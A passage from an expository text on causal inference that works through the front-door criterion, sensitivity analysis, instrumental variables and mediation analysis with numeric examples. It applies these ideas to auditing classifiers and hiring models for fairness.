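$$X \rightarrow M \rightarrow Y, \qquad X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$$

No measured variable blocks the back-door path through $U$, so back-door adjustment for the effect of $X$ is impossible. The front-door criterion sets three conditions for $M$, which can be one variable or a module:

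- **Full mediation:** every directed path from $X$ to $Y$ passes through $M$.
- **No confounding of $X$ and $M$:** there is no open back-door path from $X$ to $M$.
- **No further confounding of $M$ and $Y$:** $X$ blocks every back-door path from $M$ to $Y$.

If they hold, we can find the effect of $X$ on $M$ and the effect of $M$ on $Y$ separately, then combine them.

**Step 1: from $X$ to $M$.** The only back-door path is $X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y \leftarrow M$, which the collider $Y$ blocks. By the second condition, then, this step needs no adjustment variables:

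$$P(M = m \mid do(X = x)) = P(M = m \mid X = x)$$

**Step 2: from $M$ to $Y$.** Here there is an open back-door path, $M \leftarrow X \leftarrow U \rightarrow Y$. By the third condition, adjusting for $X$ blocks it:

$$E[Y \mid do(M = m)] = \sum_{x'} E[Y \mid X = x', M = m]\,P(X = x')$$

Full mediation lets us join the two steps. Since $X$ affects $Y$ only by changing $M$, we can average the result of step 2 over the values of $M$ that follow from setting $X$:

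$$E[Y \mid do(X = x)] = \sum_m P(M = m \mid X = x) \sum_{x'} E[Y \mid X = x', M = m]\,P(X = x')$$

In the formula, $x$ is the value of $X$ that we set, and $x'$ runs over the values that people had in the data.

Suppose $U$ is 1 for half of the population. $X$ is 1 with probability 0.8 if $U = 1$ and 0.2 if $U = 0$. $M$ is 1 with probability 0.9 if $X = 1$ and 0.1 if $X = 0$. The average outcome is

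$$E[Y \mid M, U] = 0.1 + 0.2M + 0.5U$$

The average outcome is 0.68 among people with $X = 1$ and 0.22 among people with $X = 0$, so the raw difference is 0.46. An analyst who has no data on $U$ can still calculate these averages:

| | $X = 0$ | $X = 1$ | Average over $X$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M = 0$ | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| $M = 1$ | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.55 |

The last column is step 2. It weights both values of $X$ equally because each occurs in half of the population. Combining it with step 1 gives

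$$E[Y \mid do(X = 1)] = 0.9 \times 0.55 + 0.1 \times 0.35 = 0.53$$

$$E[Y \mid do(X = 0)] = 0.1 \times 0.55 + 0.9 \times 0.35 = 0.37$$

The difference is 0.16, which is the true effect, because setting $X$ to 1 raises the probability of $M = 1$ by 0.8, and $M$ raises the outcome by 0.2. In a linear model, the method amounts to multiplying two regression coefficients. For more complex relationships, Xu and Gretton estimate both steps with neural networks.

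Now let $X$ also have a small direct effect, so that the average outcome is $0.1 + 0.05X + 0.2M + 0.5U$. The true effect rises to 0.21. In the table, both entries for $X = 1$ rise by 0.05 and both averages rise by 0.025, so the difference between the averages is still 0.20 and the formula still returns 0.16. The error equals the direct effect. If the direct effect were −0.20 instead, the true effect would be −0.04 and the formula's result would have the wrong sign.

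In these cases, the 0.16 is still the part of the effect that passes through $M$. Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects* (2017). According to *Proximal Inference for Indirect and Intervening Effects in Population Interventions* (2025), the general version needs an untestable assumption that Pearl's original result does not.

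### Why suitable mediators are rare

In Pearl's example, tar in the lungs is the mediator between smoking and cancer, and the hidden confounder is a gene that causes both cancer and a craving for nicotine. Critics have objected that smoking might cause cancer in ways that do not involve tar, which would violate full mediation, and that a hazardous workplace could cause both tar deposits and cancer, which would make it a new hidden confounder. The data must also include smokers without tar and nonsmokers with it, because step 2 compares people who have different amounts of tar but the same smoking habits.

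When the mediator is a module, its features must together carry the whole effect of $X$ on $Y$, and none may share a hidden cause with either. These requirements can conflict, because adding a feature to capture a path that bypassed the module may also introduce a hidden cause shared with $X$ or $Y$. In the subscriber simulation, interactions with the customer carry less than half of a sales call's effect. Almost half passes through customers' need for the product, so the module would have to include need, which nobody recorded.

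A hidden cause of $M$ and $Y$ does more damage when $X$ and $M$ are closely related. Thoemmes and Kim (2023), in *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*, derived the error for linear models in which every variable has a variance of 1. If only the third condition fails, the error is

$$\frac{\alpha\,\delta}{1 - \alpha^2}$$

where $\alpha$ is the effect of $X$ on $M$ and $\delta$ is the correlation that the hidden cause adds between $M$ and $Y$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the error is 0.03 for $\alpha = 0.3$ and 0.22 for $\alpha = 0.8$. If $X$ largely determines $M$, people with the same $X$ differ little in $M$, and the hidden cause can account for much of the difference that remains.

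Thoemmes and Kim also compared the method with the raw association over a wide grid of possible violations of its assumptions. The method's error was equal or smaller in only 27% of cases. The grid was artificial, so this figure isn't an estimate for real studies, but it is a reason not to use the front-door formula merely because a mediator is available. Glynn and Kashin (2018) are more optimistic. In *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding*, they derived formulas for the method's bias and found that the method can be a useful alternative to back-door adjustment even when its assumptions fail.

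*An Introduction to Causal Discovery* (2024) describes the front-door criterion as virtually absent from the social sciences. Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler (2024), in *The Paper of How*, found an unusually favourable case for using it in data on 95.7 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago. Passengers could agree to share a ride for a lower fare. Only 8.7% of those who agreed left a tip, compared with 20.4% of the others. Thrift is a likely hidden confounder, because thrifty people may choose the cheaper service and tip less. The mediator is whether the passenger actually shared the ride. This depended on whether the company's algorithm found somebody going the same way, which it did for 70% of those who agreed.

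Bellemare and colleagues compared rides with the same origin, destination and two-hour time slot, and controlled for the fare. In this comparison, riders who agreed to share were 6.3 percentage points less likely to tip. In the front-door calculation, agreeing raised the chance of a shared ride by 67.7 points, and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points. Multiplying these two effects gives a reduction in tipping of only about 0.8 points.

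The calculation attributes the other 5.5 points to differences between the people who choose each service. If agreeing to share made people tip less even when they ended up riding alone, the 5.5 points would also include that effect. The estimate also applies only to passengers who agreed, since the others never shared a ride. Still, the example suggests looking for suitable mediators in settings where people choose $X$ for reasons nobody records and a known, partly random process then determines $M$.

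### Confounding by properties that nobody labelled

Pixels' effects on a model's output can't have hidden confounders, because the computer calculates the output from the pixels alone. But people usually want an explanation in terms of properties such as "the bird has a curved beak" or "there is fluid around the lung". These are facts about the scene, not inputs to the model, and they influence many pixels at once. Somebody has to decide which properties to label, and an unlabelled one may influence both a labelled property and the model's output.

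Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2025), in *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, address this problem by learning a causal graph that allows for hidden causes. They need only the labelled properties and the model's predictions, so an auditor can use the method without access to the model. An existing algorithm called FCI begins with a graph in which every pair of variables is connected. It removes a connection when a statistical test finds the two variables independent, either outright or after holding others fixed. The pattern of independences then determines the direction of some of the remaining connections. For a property $Z$ and the model's output $\hat Y$, the possible results are:

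| Connection | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $Z \rightarrow \hat Y$ | $Z$ is a cause of the output, perhaps through other variables |
| $Z \leftrightarrow \hat Y$ | $Z$ is not a cause; a hidden common cause links them |
| $Z \circ\!\!\rightarrow \hat Y$ | $Z$ may be a cause, but the data can't rule out hidden confounding |

Sani and colleagues first tested the method on simulated images of shapes, where they knew what caused the classifier's output. They built the classifier so that its output depended only on horizontal and vertical bars. Triangles were more common in images with horizontal bars, so they were associated with the output without affecting it. They then left horizontal bars out of the labels, which made the bars a hidden confounder. FCI correctly found that a hidden common cause linked triangles to the output, and it marked vertical bars as a possible cause of the output.

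This result was possible because, in the simulation, a circle makes a triangle more likely. If triangles affected the output, images with circles would tend to get different outputs from images without them. There was no such difference, so triangles could not be a cause. This reasoning depends on an assumption called faithfulness, which rules out effects that happen to cancel exactly.

The second experiment used a network that sorted photographs of birds into nine groups with 87% accuracy. Sani and colleagues ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data with 26 labelled attributes. FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes of the output. LIME and SHAP highlighted regions of the photographs, but a highlighted wing does not show whether the network used its shape or its pattern.

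The third experiment used a network that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays with 75% accuracy. The most consistent possible causes of its output were three findings that doctors associate with pneumonia: fluid around the lung, partial collapse of the lung, and abnormal material in the lung tissue. The choice of comparison images weakens this result. All 120 came from patients whose reports listed no findings, so any finding identified an image as a pneumonia case. That selection could by itself link the more common findings to the output. The simulation is the only real test of the method's accuracy, because nobody knows the true causes of the output in the bird or X-ray experiments.

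The method also doesn't estimate the size of an effect, and often it can only show that something is a possible cause. Sani and colleagues acknowledge that the results may then be only weakly informative. In their view, such an analysis has not failed, but it supports only a negative conclusion, for example that the labels and background assumptions are too limited to identify the causes of the output. They looked for ways to extract suitable properties from images automatically, but found none that fitted their purpose.

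### How strong would a hidden cause have to be?

An analyst who can't rule out a hidden confounder can ask how strong it would have to be to overturn the result. This is called sensitivity analysis. If a hidden yes-or-no variable $U$ has the same effect on the outcome whatever the value of $X$, then

$$\text{raw difference} = \text{true effect} + b\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

where $b$ is the effect of $U$ on the outcome, and $p_1$ and $p_0$ are the proportions of people with $U = 1$ in the groups with $X = 1$ and $X = 0$. In the front-door example, the second term is $0.5 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.30$, which accounts for the difference between 0.46 and 0.16. To explain away all of the 0.46, a confounder with $b = 0.5$ would have to be 92 percentage points more common in one group than in the other.

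In 1959, Jerome Cornfield and colleagues considered how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. Smokers had about nine times the lung-cancer risk of nonsmokers. If a hidden trait explained all of that difference, it would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, and nobody had found such a trait.

Studies of mediators also need sensitivity analysis, because a hidden variable can influence both the mediator and the outcome even when the cause is randomized. *Sharp sensitivity bounds for mediation under unmeasured mediator-outcome confounding* (2016) describes a method in which researchers specify only two numbers for the strength of the hidden variable and assume nothing about its type. *MediPFN* (2026) uses two such numbers to calculate the largest possible bias in an effect that passes through a mediator.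 In one simulated dataset with strong confounding, this maximum was 0.332. Allowing for it widened the interval for the effect to 0.59–2.19, which still excludes zero.

Sensitivity analysis cannot measure how strong the hidden cause is. *Adaptive Bootstrap Tests for Composite Null Hypotheses in the Mediation Pathway Analysis* (2023) calculated that hidden causes would have to produce a correlation of at least 0.16 between the unexplained parts of a mediator and the outcome to reduce one estimated effect to zero. The paper takes this as a sign that the result is robust, but 0.16 is not a large correlation, and a reader who can think of a plausible hidden cause may reasonably disagree. If a result is fragile, *Bias and sensitivity analysis for unmeasured confounders in linear structural equation models* (2021) recommends measuring the suspected confounder in further research.

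### Instrumental variables

The front-door method uses a variable that comes after $X$, whereas an instrumental variable comes before it. An instrument influences $X$, shares no hidden cause with the outcome, and affects the outcome only through $X$. Suppose a hospital invites patients to an exercise programme by lottery, and anybody may join or stay away. Of the invited patients, 70% join and 45% recover within a month. Of the others, 20% join and 40% recover. The invitation raised joining by 0.50 and recovery by 0.05, so the estimated effect of the programme is

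$$\frac{0.45 - 0.40}{0.70 - 0.20} = 0.10$$

Patients' hidden reasons for joining do not bias this estimate, because the lottery does not depend on them. But the calculation assumes that the programme has the same effect on everybody. If effects differ, and the invitation discourages nobody from joining, the estimate is the average effect on patients who join only because they were invited. Pearl points out that without such assumptions, an instrument generally gives only a range for the average effect in the whole population.

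### What randomisation adds

Randomising $X$ itself removes the arrow from $U$ to $X$. If a coin toss decides $X$ in the front-door example, half of each group has $U = 1$, and the raw difference becomes $0.53 - 0.37 = 0.16$. The analyst needs no data on $U$ or $M$. With the extra direct effect of 0.05, the raw difference is 0.21, which is again correct, but the front-door formula still gives 0.16. To measure a module's effect, an experimenter randomly assigns each case to one of the two settings being compared and sets all the module's features together.

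Even in experiments, participants may drop out or fail to take their medication, as Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) note in *Causal Inference in Statistics*. If they take a different treatment from the one assigned, comparing them by assignment measures the effect of being assigned the treatment. To estimate the effect of taking it, the analyst has to use the assignment as an instrumental variable.

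Experimenting on a model is easier. Sani and colleagues describe a study of a commercial skin-cancer classifier in which researchers compared images of the same lesions with and without violet highlighting. The highlighting significantly changed how likely the classifier was to call a lesion cancerous. No hidden property of the lesion could explain the difference, because the lesion was the same in both images.

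Randomising $X$ does not randomise the mediator. In a trial of the exercise programme, patients who walk well afterwards may have been healthier to begin with, so comparing them with other patients would not give the effect of walking well on recovery.

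## How does mediation analysis divide an effect among paths?

A trial that randomly assigns an exercise programme measures the programme's total effect on recovery, but not how much of that effect comes from better walking. Mediation analysis divides a total effect into an indirect effect, which passes through a mediator, and a direct effect, which passes through all other paths. The mediator can be a single variable or a module.

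Cinelli, Feller and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in Statistics*, trace mediation analysis to linear equations from the 1920s. Researchers usually estimated the direct effect by adjusting for the mediator. Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, showed that this adjustment can bias the estimate, and that randomising the cause alone does not separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions. They also defined a "pure" direct effect that does not rely on linear equations. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, expressed direct and indirect effects in terms of causal graphs and derived a formula to calculate them from data.

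### Definitions

Let $X = 1$ if a patient joins the programme, $M = 1$ if the patient walks well some weeks later, and $Y = 1$ if the patient recovers. With the programme, 80% of patients walk well, and without it 20% do. The chance of recovery is

$$E[Y] = 0.1 + 0.1x + 0.2m + 0.3xm$$

The last term means that walking well helps more if the patient is in the programme, perhaps because the programme's harder exercises require walking well. We assume for now that patients who walk well don't otherwise differ from the rest.

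$Y(x, m)$ is the outcome if we set both the programme and the walking ability, and $M(x)$ is the walking ability that follows from setting the programme to $x$. If we set only the programme, the outcome is $Y(x, M(x))$. To separate the paths, we also need nested counterfactuals such as $Y(1, M(0))$. This is the outcome for a patient who joins the programme but walks only as well as they would have without it. Its average is $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.30$, because 20% would walk well without the programme, and the chance of recovery in the programme is 0.7 for those who walk well and 0.2 for the others. The same calculation gives all four averages:

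| | Walking as without the programme, $M(0)$ | Walking as with the programme, $M(1)$ |
|---|---|---|
| No programme, $x = 0$ | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Programme, $x = 1$ | 0.30 | 0.60 |

Each effect is a difference between two averages:

| Effect | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Total | $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | 0.46 |
| Pure direct | $E[Y(1, M(0)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | 0.16 |
| Total direct | $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(1))]$ | 0.34 |
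| Pure indirect | $E[Y(0, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))]$ | 0.12 |
| Total indirect | $E[Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))]$ | 0.30 |
| Controlled direct, at $m$ | $E[Y(1, m) - Y(0, m)]$ | 0.10 at $m = 0$; 0.40 at $m = 1$ |

An effect is pure if everything else stays at its reference value, and total if everything else has already changed. Many papers say "natural" instead, which can mean either. Pearl uses "natural indirect effect" for the pure indirect effect, here 0.12, while *Optimal Training of Fair Predictive Models* (2019) defines it as the total indirect effect, here 0.30.

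The controlled direct effect holds the mediator at the same value for everybody. The pure direct effect averages the controlled effects over the mediator values people would have without the programme, which gives $0.8 \times 0.10 + 0.2 \times 0.40 = 0.16$. The two can differ for a single person. Pearl imagines a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a certain drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug's pure direct effect on this patient is zero because the patient would take no aspirin without treatment, but the controlled direct effect with aspirin is not zero.

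There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding the mediator at a fixed value doesn't block the direct path. We could change $M$ from 0 to 1 while keeping $X$ fixed, but Cinelli and colleagues point out that this can change the outcome even if $X$ doesn't affect $M$.

### Why the parts do not simply add up

The pure direct and pure indirect effects add up to 0.28, but the total effect is 0.46. The missing 0.18 is the interaction. It arises because the programme makes walking well more valuable and also makes it more common:

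$$0.3 \times (0.8 - 0.2) = 0.18$$

To make two parts add up to the total, we have to assign the interaction to one of them:

$$0.46 = \underbrace{0.16}_{\text{pure direct}} + \underbrace{0.30}_{\text{total indirect}} = \underbrace{0.34}_{\text{total direct}} + \underbrace{0.12}_{\text{pure indirect}}$$

The share of the effect that passes through walking is therefore 65% by the first split and 26% by the second. The relevant figure depends on what the hospital wants to know. If the programme no longer improved walking, its benefit would fall by 0.30. If the hospital could give patients the same improvement in walking without the programme, recovery would rise by 0.12. A Shapley value for each path would divide the interaction equally, giving 0.25 for the direct path and 0.21 for the indirect one, but the 0.21 measures neither of these changes.

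In an extreme case, the interaction is the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example of a drug that activates a protein in the body and then attacks a disease together with it. Neither the drug nor the activated protein affects the disease alone, so both pure effects are zero even though the drug works.

Reporting the interaction separately avoids the choice. The statistician Tyler VanderWeele proposed a split into four parts, which *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* writes in nested counterfactuals. In the exercise example, the parts are:

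- 0.10 from the programme itself when nobody walks well (the controlled direct effect at $m = 0$);
- 0.06 from the interaction in patients who would walk well anyway ($0.3 \times 0.2$);
- 0.18 from the interaction that the improvement in walking brings about;
- 0.12 from the improvement in walking alone.

The first two parts sum to the pure direct effect. In linear models without an interaction term, the second and third parts are zero, and the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

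### Total and direct effects with opposite signs

A direct effect can also have the opposite sign from the total effect. Pearl gives the example of a contraceptive pill suspected of causing blood clots. Pregnancy also makes clots more likely, and the pill prevents pregnancy. The pill's total effect therefore depends on how likely the women who take it would otherwise be to become pregnant, while its direct effect on clotting does not.

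The Boston data of Zhao and Hastie contain such a reversal. Homes farther from the employment centres were worth more overall, but less than otherwise similar homes closer in. To interpret the first trend as the total effect of distance, they assumed that no other variable in the data affects an area's location.

For the direct effect, they drew a separate curve for each area, as they had for pollution. Each curve holds the area's other features fixed, so it estimates the controlled direct effect at those values. The curves fall substantially only at distances below 2 on the dataset's scale, so the direct effect is large only very near the centres.

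A mediator such as crime could plausibly explain the reversal, but the analysis does not establish that it does. Even if none of the other features causes an area's location, location and home values may share a hidden cause, such as the way the city grew along the coast. The curves also hold every other feature fixed, so they don't show how much of the total effect passes through crime.

In data on 398 car models, Zhao and Hastie found total and direct effects that differed in size but not in sign. Japanese cars got the most miles per gallon and American cars the fewest, but American engines were on average more than twice as large. Country of origin made only a slight difference to mileage when engine size and the other features were held fixed.

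### The mediation formula

Controlled effects need only the adjustment formulas for setting several variables together. The pure direct and total indirect effects need the average of $Y(1, M(0))$, and the total direct and pure indirect effects need the average of $Y(0, M(1))$. Nobody can observe either outcome directly, but the mediation formula calculates the averages by combining data from both groups:

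$$E[Y(x, M(x'))] = \sum_{c}\sum_m E[Y \mid X = x, M = m, C = c]\;P(M = m \mid X = x', C = c)\;P(C = c)$$

$C$ stands for confounders measured before the cause. In the exercise example there are none. For $Y(1, M(0))$, the recovery rates come from patients in the programme, and the proportion who walk well comes from patients outside it, which gives the 0.30 calculated earlier. Substituting this into the definitions gives

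$$\text{pure direct effect} = \sum_m \bigl(E[Y \mid 1, m] - E[Y \mid 0, m]\bigr)\,P(m \mid 0)$$

$$\text{pure indirect effect} = \sum_m E[Y \mid 0, m]\,\bigl(P(m \mid 1) - P(m \mid 0)\bigr)$$

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) lists four assumptions behind the formula. Within each group that $C$ defines:

1. nothing unmeasured confounds the cause and the outcome;
2. nothing unmeasured confounds the mediator and the outcome;
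3. nothing unmeasured confounds the cause and the mediator;
4. $Y(x, m)$ is independent of $M(x')$, even when $x$ and $x'$ differ.

For each mediator value the formula uses, the data must also include cases under both settings of the cause. Assigning people to the programme by lottery guarantees the first and third assumptions but not the second. If researchers could set walking ability, assigning it by a second lottery could guarantee the second assumption too.

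Estimation takes more modelling than ordinary adjustment. An analyst can model the cause, the mediator and the outcome, and combine the three models so that the estimate is correct in large samples if any two are right. Cinelli and colleagues note that this property, called "triply robust", is weaker than the "doubly robust" property of ordinary estimators, which need only one correct model out of two.

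### An assumption that joins two worlds

The fourth assumption, cross-world independence, is that $Y(1, m)$ and $M(0)$ are independent. $Y(1, m)$ refers to what happens if the patient joins the programme, and $M(0)$ to what happens if the same patient stays away, but the same patient cannot do both. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, no physical experiment can ensure this independence.

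To observe $Y(1, M(0))$ for one patient, researchers would have to keep the patient out of the programme, record how well they walk, then return them to their original state and start again with the programme. This is hardly ever possible with people, but a researcher can do it with a neural network by running the network twice and copying a component's value from one run into the other (activation patching).

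Pearl's conditions include a case in which cross-world independence always holds, where each variable has its own noise term, independent of the others. Some defenders of the assumption have argued that it is hard to think of a realistic case in which it fails without ordinary confounding. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, give a hypothetical study of river blindness as a counterexample.

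In one example, shops sell the drug ivermectin as a cure, and researchers test it in a randomised trial. The drug can damage some patients' eyes through an immune reaction, so people in the trial have access to a clinic that treats this side effect. Outside the trial, people decide for themselves whether to buy the drug, and they have no clinic. The cause is being in the trial, the mediator is taking the drug, and the outcome is poor vision. The pure direct effect is the effect of having a clinic if people take the drug as they would by their own choice.

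Suppose half of the people readily accept medical care. Outside the trial they all buy the drug, and nobody else does. In the trial, only they go to the clinic. The risks of poor vision are:

| | Drug, accepts care | Drug, declines care | No drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| With clinic | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Without clinic | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

If people take the drug by choice, those who take it are the ones who would use the clinic. The clinic lowers their risk by 0.2 and does nothing for the other half, so the true pure direct effect is −0.10. But the trial gives the drug to people at random, and the average risk among those who take it is 0.2. The mediation formula therefore returns

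$$0.5 \times (0.2 - 0.3) + 0.5 \times (0.5 - 0.5) = -0.05$$

which is half of the true effect.

Randomising both trial membership and the drug would not expose the error. All four groups would have the same risks as in the existing data, so an analyst would find no sign of confounding. Willingness to accept care affects the choice of drug only outside the trial and the outcome only inside it, so it is a common cause only across the two worlds, never within either. Opening the clinic to people outside the trial would expose the error, but an analyst who knew only about the trial, the drug and the outcome would have no reason to try this.

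Although the assumption may often hold, the example shows that an analyst cannot defend it by pointing to a successful experiment on the cause and the mediator, and has to argue from knowledge of how the data arose. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) notes that cross-world independence is not strictly necessary, since other assumptions can also identify the effects.

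Without any such assumption, the data give only a range for each effect. Robins and colleagues give bounds for when the mediator and the outcome each take two values. For the exercise programme, the average of $Y(1, M(0))$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.40. The pure direct effect then lies between −0.14 and 0.26, so even its sign is unknown. The total indirect effect lies between 0.20 and 0.60, so we can still conclude that walking matters.

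### Splitting the cause instead

Robins and colleagues propose dividing the cause into components that someone could administer separately. Their example builds on Pearl's argument for why pure direct effects matter. Researchers have data from a trial in which some smokers gave up cigarettes, and they want to predict the rate of heart attacks if smokers switched to nicotine-free cigarettes. Suppose nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and the other substances in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. A person who smokes nicotine-free cigarettes then has the same blood pressure as if they didn't smoke, but is still exposed to the other substances. The outcome is $Y(1, M(0))$, where $X$ is smoking and $M$ is high blood pressure.

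If nothing confounds blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula gives the predicted heart attack rate from existing data, even though nobody in the data smoked nicotine-free cigarettes. Once such cigarettes exist, a trial can test the prediction, which removes the main objection to the cross-world assumption. The effect also now belongs to a specific product, which answers the complaint, reviewed by Naimi (2014), that the policy meaning of these effects is ambiguous.

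The method depends on finding components of the treatment that each act through only one path. An exercise programme might consist of walking drills and breathing exercises, but the drills probably help recovery in ways other than improving walking, and the breathing exercises may improve walking too. *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) describes these "separable effects" as effects of new, modified treatments. This makes them testable, but they are no longer effects of the original treatment.

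### When the cause affects a confounder of the mediator

Suppose the programme also affects pain $L$, and pain influences both walking and recovery:

$$X \rightarrow L \rightarrow M \rightarrow Y, \qquad L \rightarrow Y, \qquad X \rightarrow M, \qquad X \rightarrow Y$$

Pain confounds walking and recovery, but it is also an effect of the programme. Written out in full, the nested counterfactual is

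$$Y\bigl(1,\; L(1),\; M(0, L(0))\bigr)$$

The same patient must have the pain level of somebody in the programme for pain's effect on recovery, and the pain level of somebody outside the programme for pain's effect on walking. Measuring pain does not help, because no data show both levels for one patient.

In a small example, half of the patients are free of pain with the programme, and half are free of pain without it. Patients walk well exactly when they have no pain, and recover exactly when they have no pain and walk well. Two cases fit these facts. In the first, the programme changes nobody's pain, so it changes nobody's walking either, and the total indirect effect through walking is 0. In the second, the programme relieves everybody who would have had pain and causes pain in everybody else. Those who are free of pain in the programme would not have walked well outside it, so the average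 of $Y(1, M(0))$ is 0 and the total indirect effect is 0.50. Every possible experiment on the programme, pain and walking gives the same results in both cases.

Variables like $L$ are common. *Causal mediation approaches for understanding pathways to inequalities and policy entry points* argues that they are almost always present in research on health inequalities, because social and economic circumstances affect nearly every part of life. *Do Chest Compressions Benefit the Brain Beyond Restoring Circulation* studies resuscitation by bystanders, with the return of the patient's circulation as the mediator. The patient's heart rhythm affects both the mediator and the outcome, but ambulance crews record it after compressions have begun, so the compressions may already have changed it. The study therefore presents its estimates adjusted for heart rhythm as a conservative lower bound.

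One solution is to treat pain and walking as a single module. The effect through the module no longer requires two pain levels in one patient, and the mediation formula applies if the programme affects no other confounder of the module and the outcome. However, this approach doesn't separate the effect through walking from the effect through pain.

Interventional effects keep the mediators apart by changing the question. Instead of giving each patient the walking ability that this patient would have had, we give each one a random draw $G(x')$ from the walking abilities of similar patients under setting $x'$. Zhou and Wodtke (2025), in *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, define

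$$\text{interventional direct effect} = E[Y(1, G(0)) - Y(0, G(0))]$$

$$\text{interventional indirect effect} = E[Y(1, G(1)) - Y(1, G(0))]$$

and identify the averages with a version of the g-formula:

$$E[Y(x, G(x'))] = \sum_{c,l,m} E[Y \mid x, l, m, c]\;P(l \mid x, c)\;P(m \mid x', c)\;P(c)$$

Pain now follows from the programme's actual setting, and walking comes from a separate draw that does not depend on the patient's own pain. The formula requires the usual confounding assumptions, with $L$ as one of the measured confounders, but not cross-world independence. *Inverse probability weighting-based mediation analysis for microbiome data* uses these effects in a leukaemia study for this reason.

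However, interventional effects describe only a shift in a population, not a mechanism in individual patients. In both stories about pain, the interventional indirect effect is 0 because the programme doesn't change how many patients walk well. In the second story, the programme does cause large changes, but they cancel out in the count.

An interventional indirect effect can also be nonzero when nobody has an indirect effect. Suppose half of the patients walk well only with the programme, but their recovery doesn't depend on walking. For the other half, recovery depends entirely on walking, but the programme doesn't change how they walk, and half of them walk well either way. The programme raises the share of all patients who walk well from 25% to 75%. If nothing recorded beforehand distinguishes the two kinds of patient, random draws give that increase to the second kind as well, and the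 interventional indirect effect is $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) examines when such an effect does measure mediation. One sufficient condition is that the cause splits into separable components.

The two interventional effects add up to what Zhou and Wodtke call the overall effect. It can differ from the total effect, because the random draw breaks the link between a patient's pain and walking.

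### Does a module carry the influence of a protected attribute?

In discrimination cases, American courts have asked whether an employer would have acted the same way if an employee's sex or race had been different and everything else the same. Pearl translates this question into a pure direct effect. Let $X = 0$ for men and $X = 1$ for women, let $M$ be the applicants' qualifications, and let $Y = 1$ if the employer hires them. The pure direct effect is the change in men's hiring rate if employers treated men's applications as though they came from women. The pure indirect effect is the change in that rate if men had women's qualifications and employers still treated them as men.

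A path-specific effect extends this to any chosen set of paths. We change $X$ along those paths and keep it at the reference value along the others. Suppose sex influences an applicant's field of study $L$, both influence work experience $M$, and all three influence hiring. The quantity we need is

$$E\bigl[Y(x_3, L(x_1), M(x_2, L(x_1)))\bigr] = \sum_{l,m} E[Y \mid x_3, l, m]\;P(m \mid x_2, l)\;P(l \mid x_1)$$

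if no confounding remains and cross-world independence holds for both mediators. All three values start at 0. Changing $x_3$ to 1 gives the direct effect of sex on hiring. Changing $x_2$ next gives the effect that passes through experience but not through field of study. Changing $x_1$ last gives everything that passes through field of study, including the part that continues through experience. The three effects add up to the total effect, although another order of changes can divide it differently.

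The last effect covers two paths, and the formula can't separate them. To isolate the path from field of study straight to hiring, we would need $L(1)$ for its influence on hiring and $L(0)$ for its influence on experience. This is the same contradiction as with pain. A variable in this position is called a "recanting witness". In general, a path-specific effect is not identifiable if the cause reaches a variable along a chosen path, and both a chosen path and an excluded path lead from that variable to the outcome. *Causal Diagrams for Interference* (2014) credits this rule to Avin, Shpitser and Pearl. *On the magnitude, sign and ranking of recanting-twin path-specific effects* (2026) confirms that identifying the effect takes stronger assumptions about how the data arose.

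An auditor can choose the module to avoid this problem, but the answer still depends on the graph. In *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*, Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) analysed the income gap between men and women in American census data twice, with an income of at most $50,000 a year as the outcome.

| | First graph | Second graph |
|---|---|---|
| Confounders | education | household relationship, native country |
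| Mediators | working hours | working hours, occupation |
| Raw difference, women minus men | about 19 points | 17.4 points |
| Direct effect of sex | about 16 points | −0.5 points |
| Total effect of sex | not much below the raw difference | 0.5 points |

In the second analysis, the module of working hours and occupation accounted for about 1 point of the gap, and roughly three quarters of that came from occupation. Household relationship accounted for nearly all the rest of the gap. Because it was a confounder in the graph, the analysis did not count its share as an effect of sex.

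That choice is hard to defend. Being a husband or a wife does not cause a person's sex, and it may well be one of the ways sex affects income. If household relationship is a mediator, most of the gap could be part of the effect of sex. The categories "husband" and "wife" also nearly determine a person's sex, so the data allow hardly any comparisons between men and women within either category. Berarducci and colleagues call their reading of the second result speculative.

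Auditing a hiring model is easier than auditing the employer if the module contains every input except sex. The output is then a fixed function $f(x, m)$, so for any given $m$, $f(1, m)$ is the same for every applicant, and cross-world independence holds automatically. To estimate the average of $f(1, M(0))$, the auditor takes the men's records, changes the entry for sex to "female", and runs the model. If the model has no entry for sex, then sex has no direct effect on the output, and its whole effect passes through the module.

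For a smaller module, such as work experience alone, the auditor also needs to know how sex affects the other inputs. If one of those inputs is field of study, and it influences experience, then field of study is again a recanting witness, even though the auditor can run the model on any input.

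## How is mediation analysis carried out inside a neural network?

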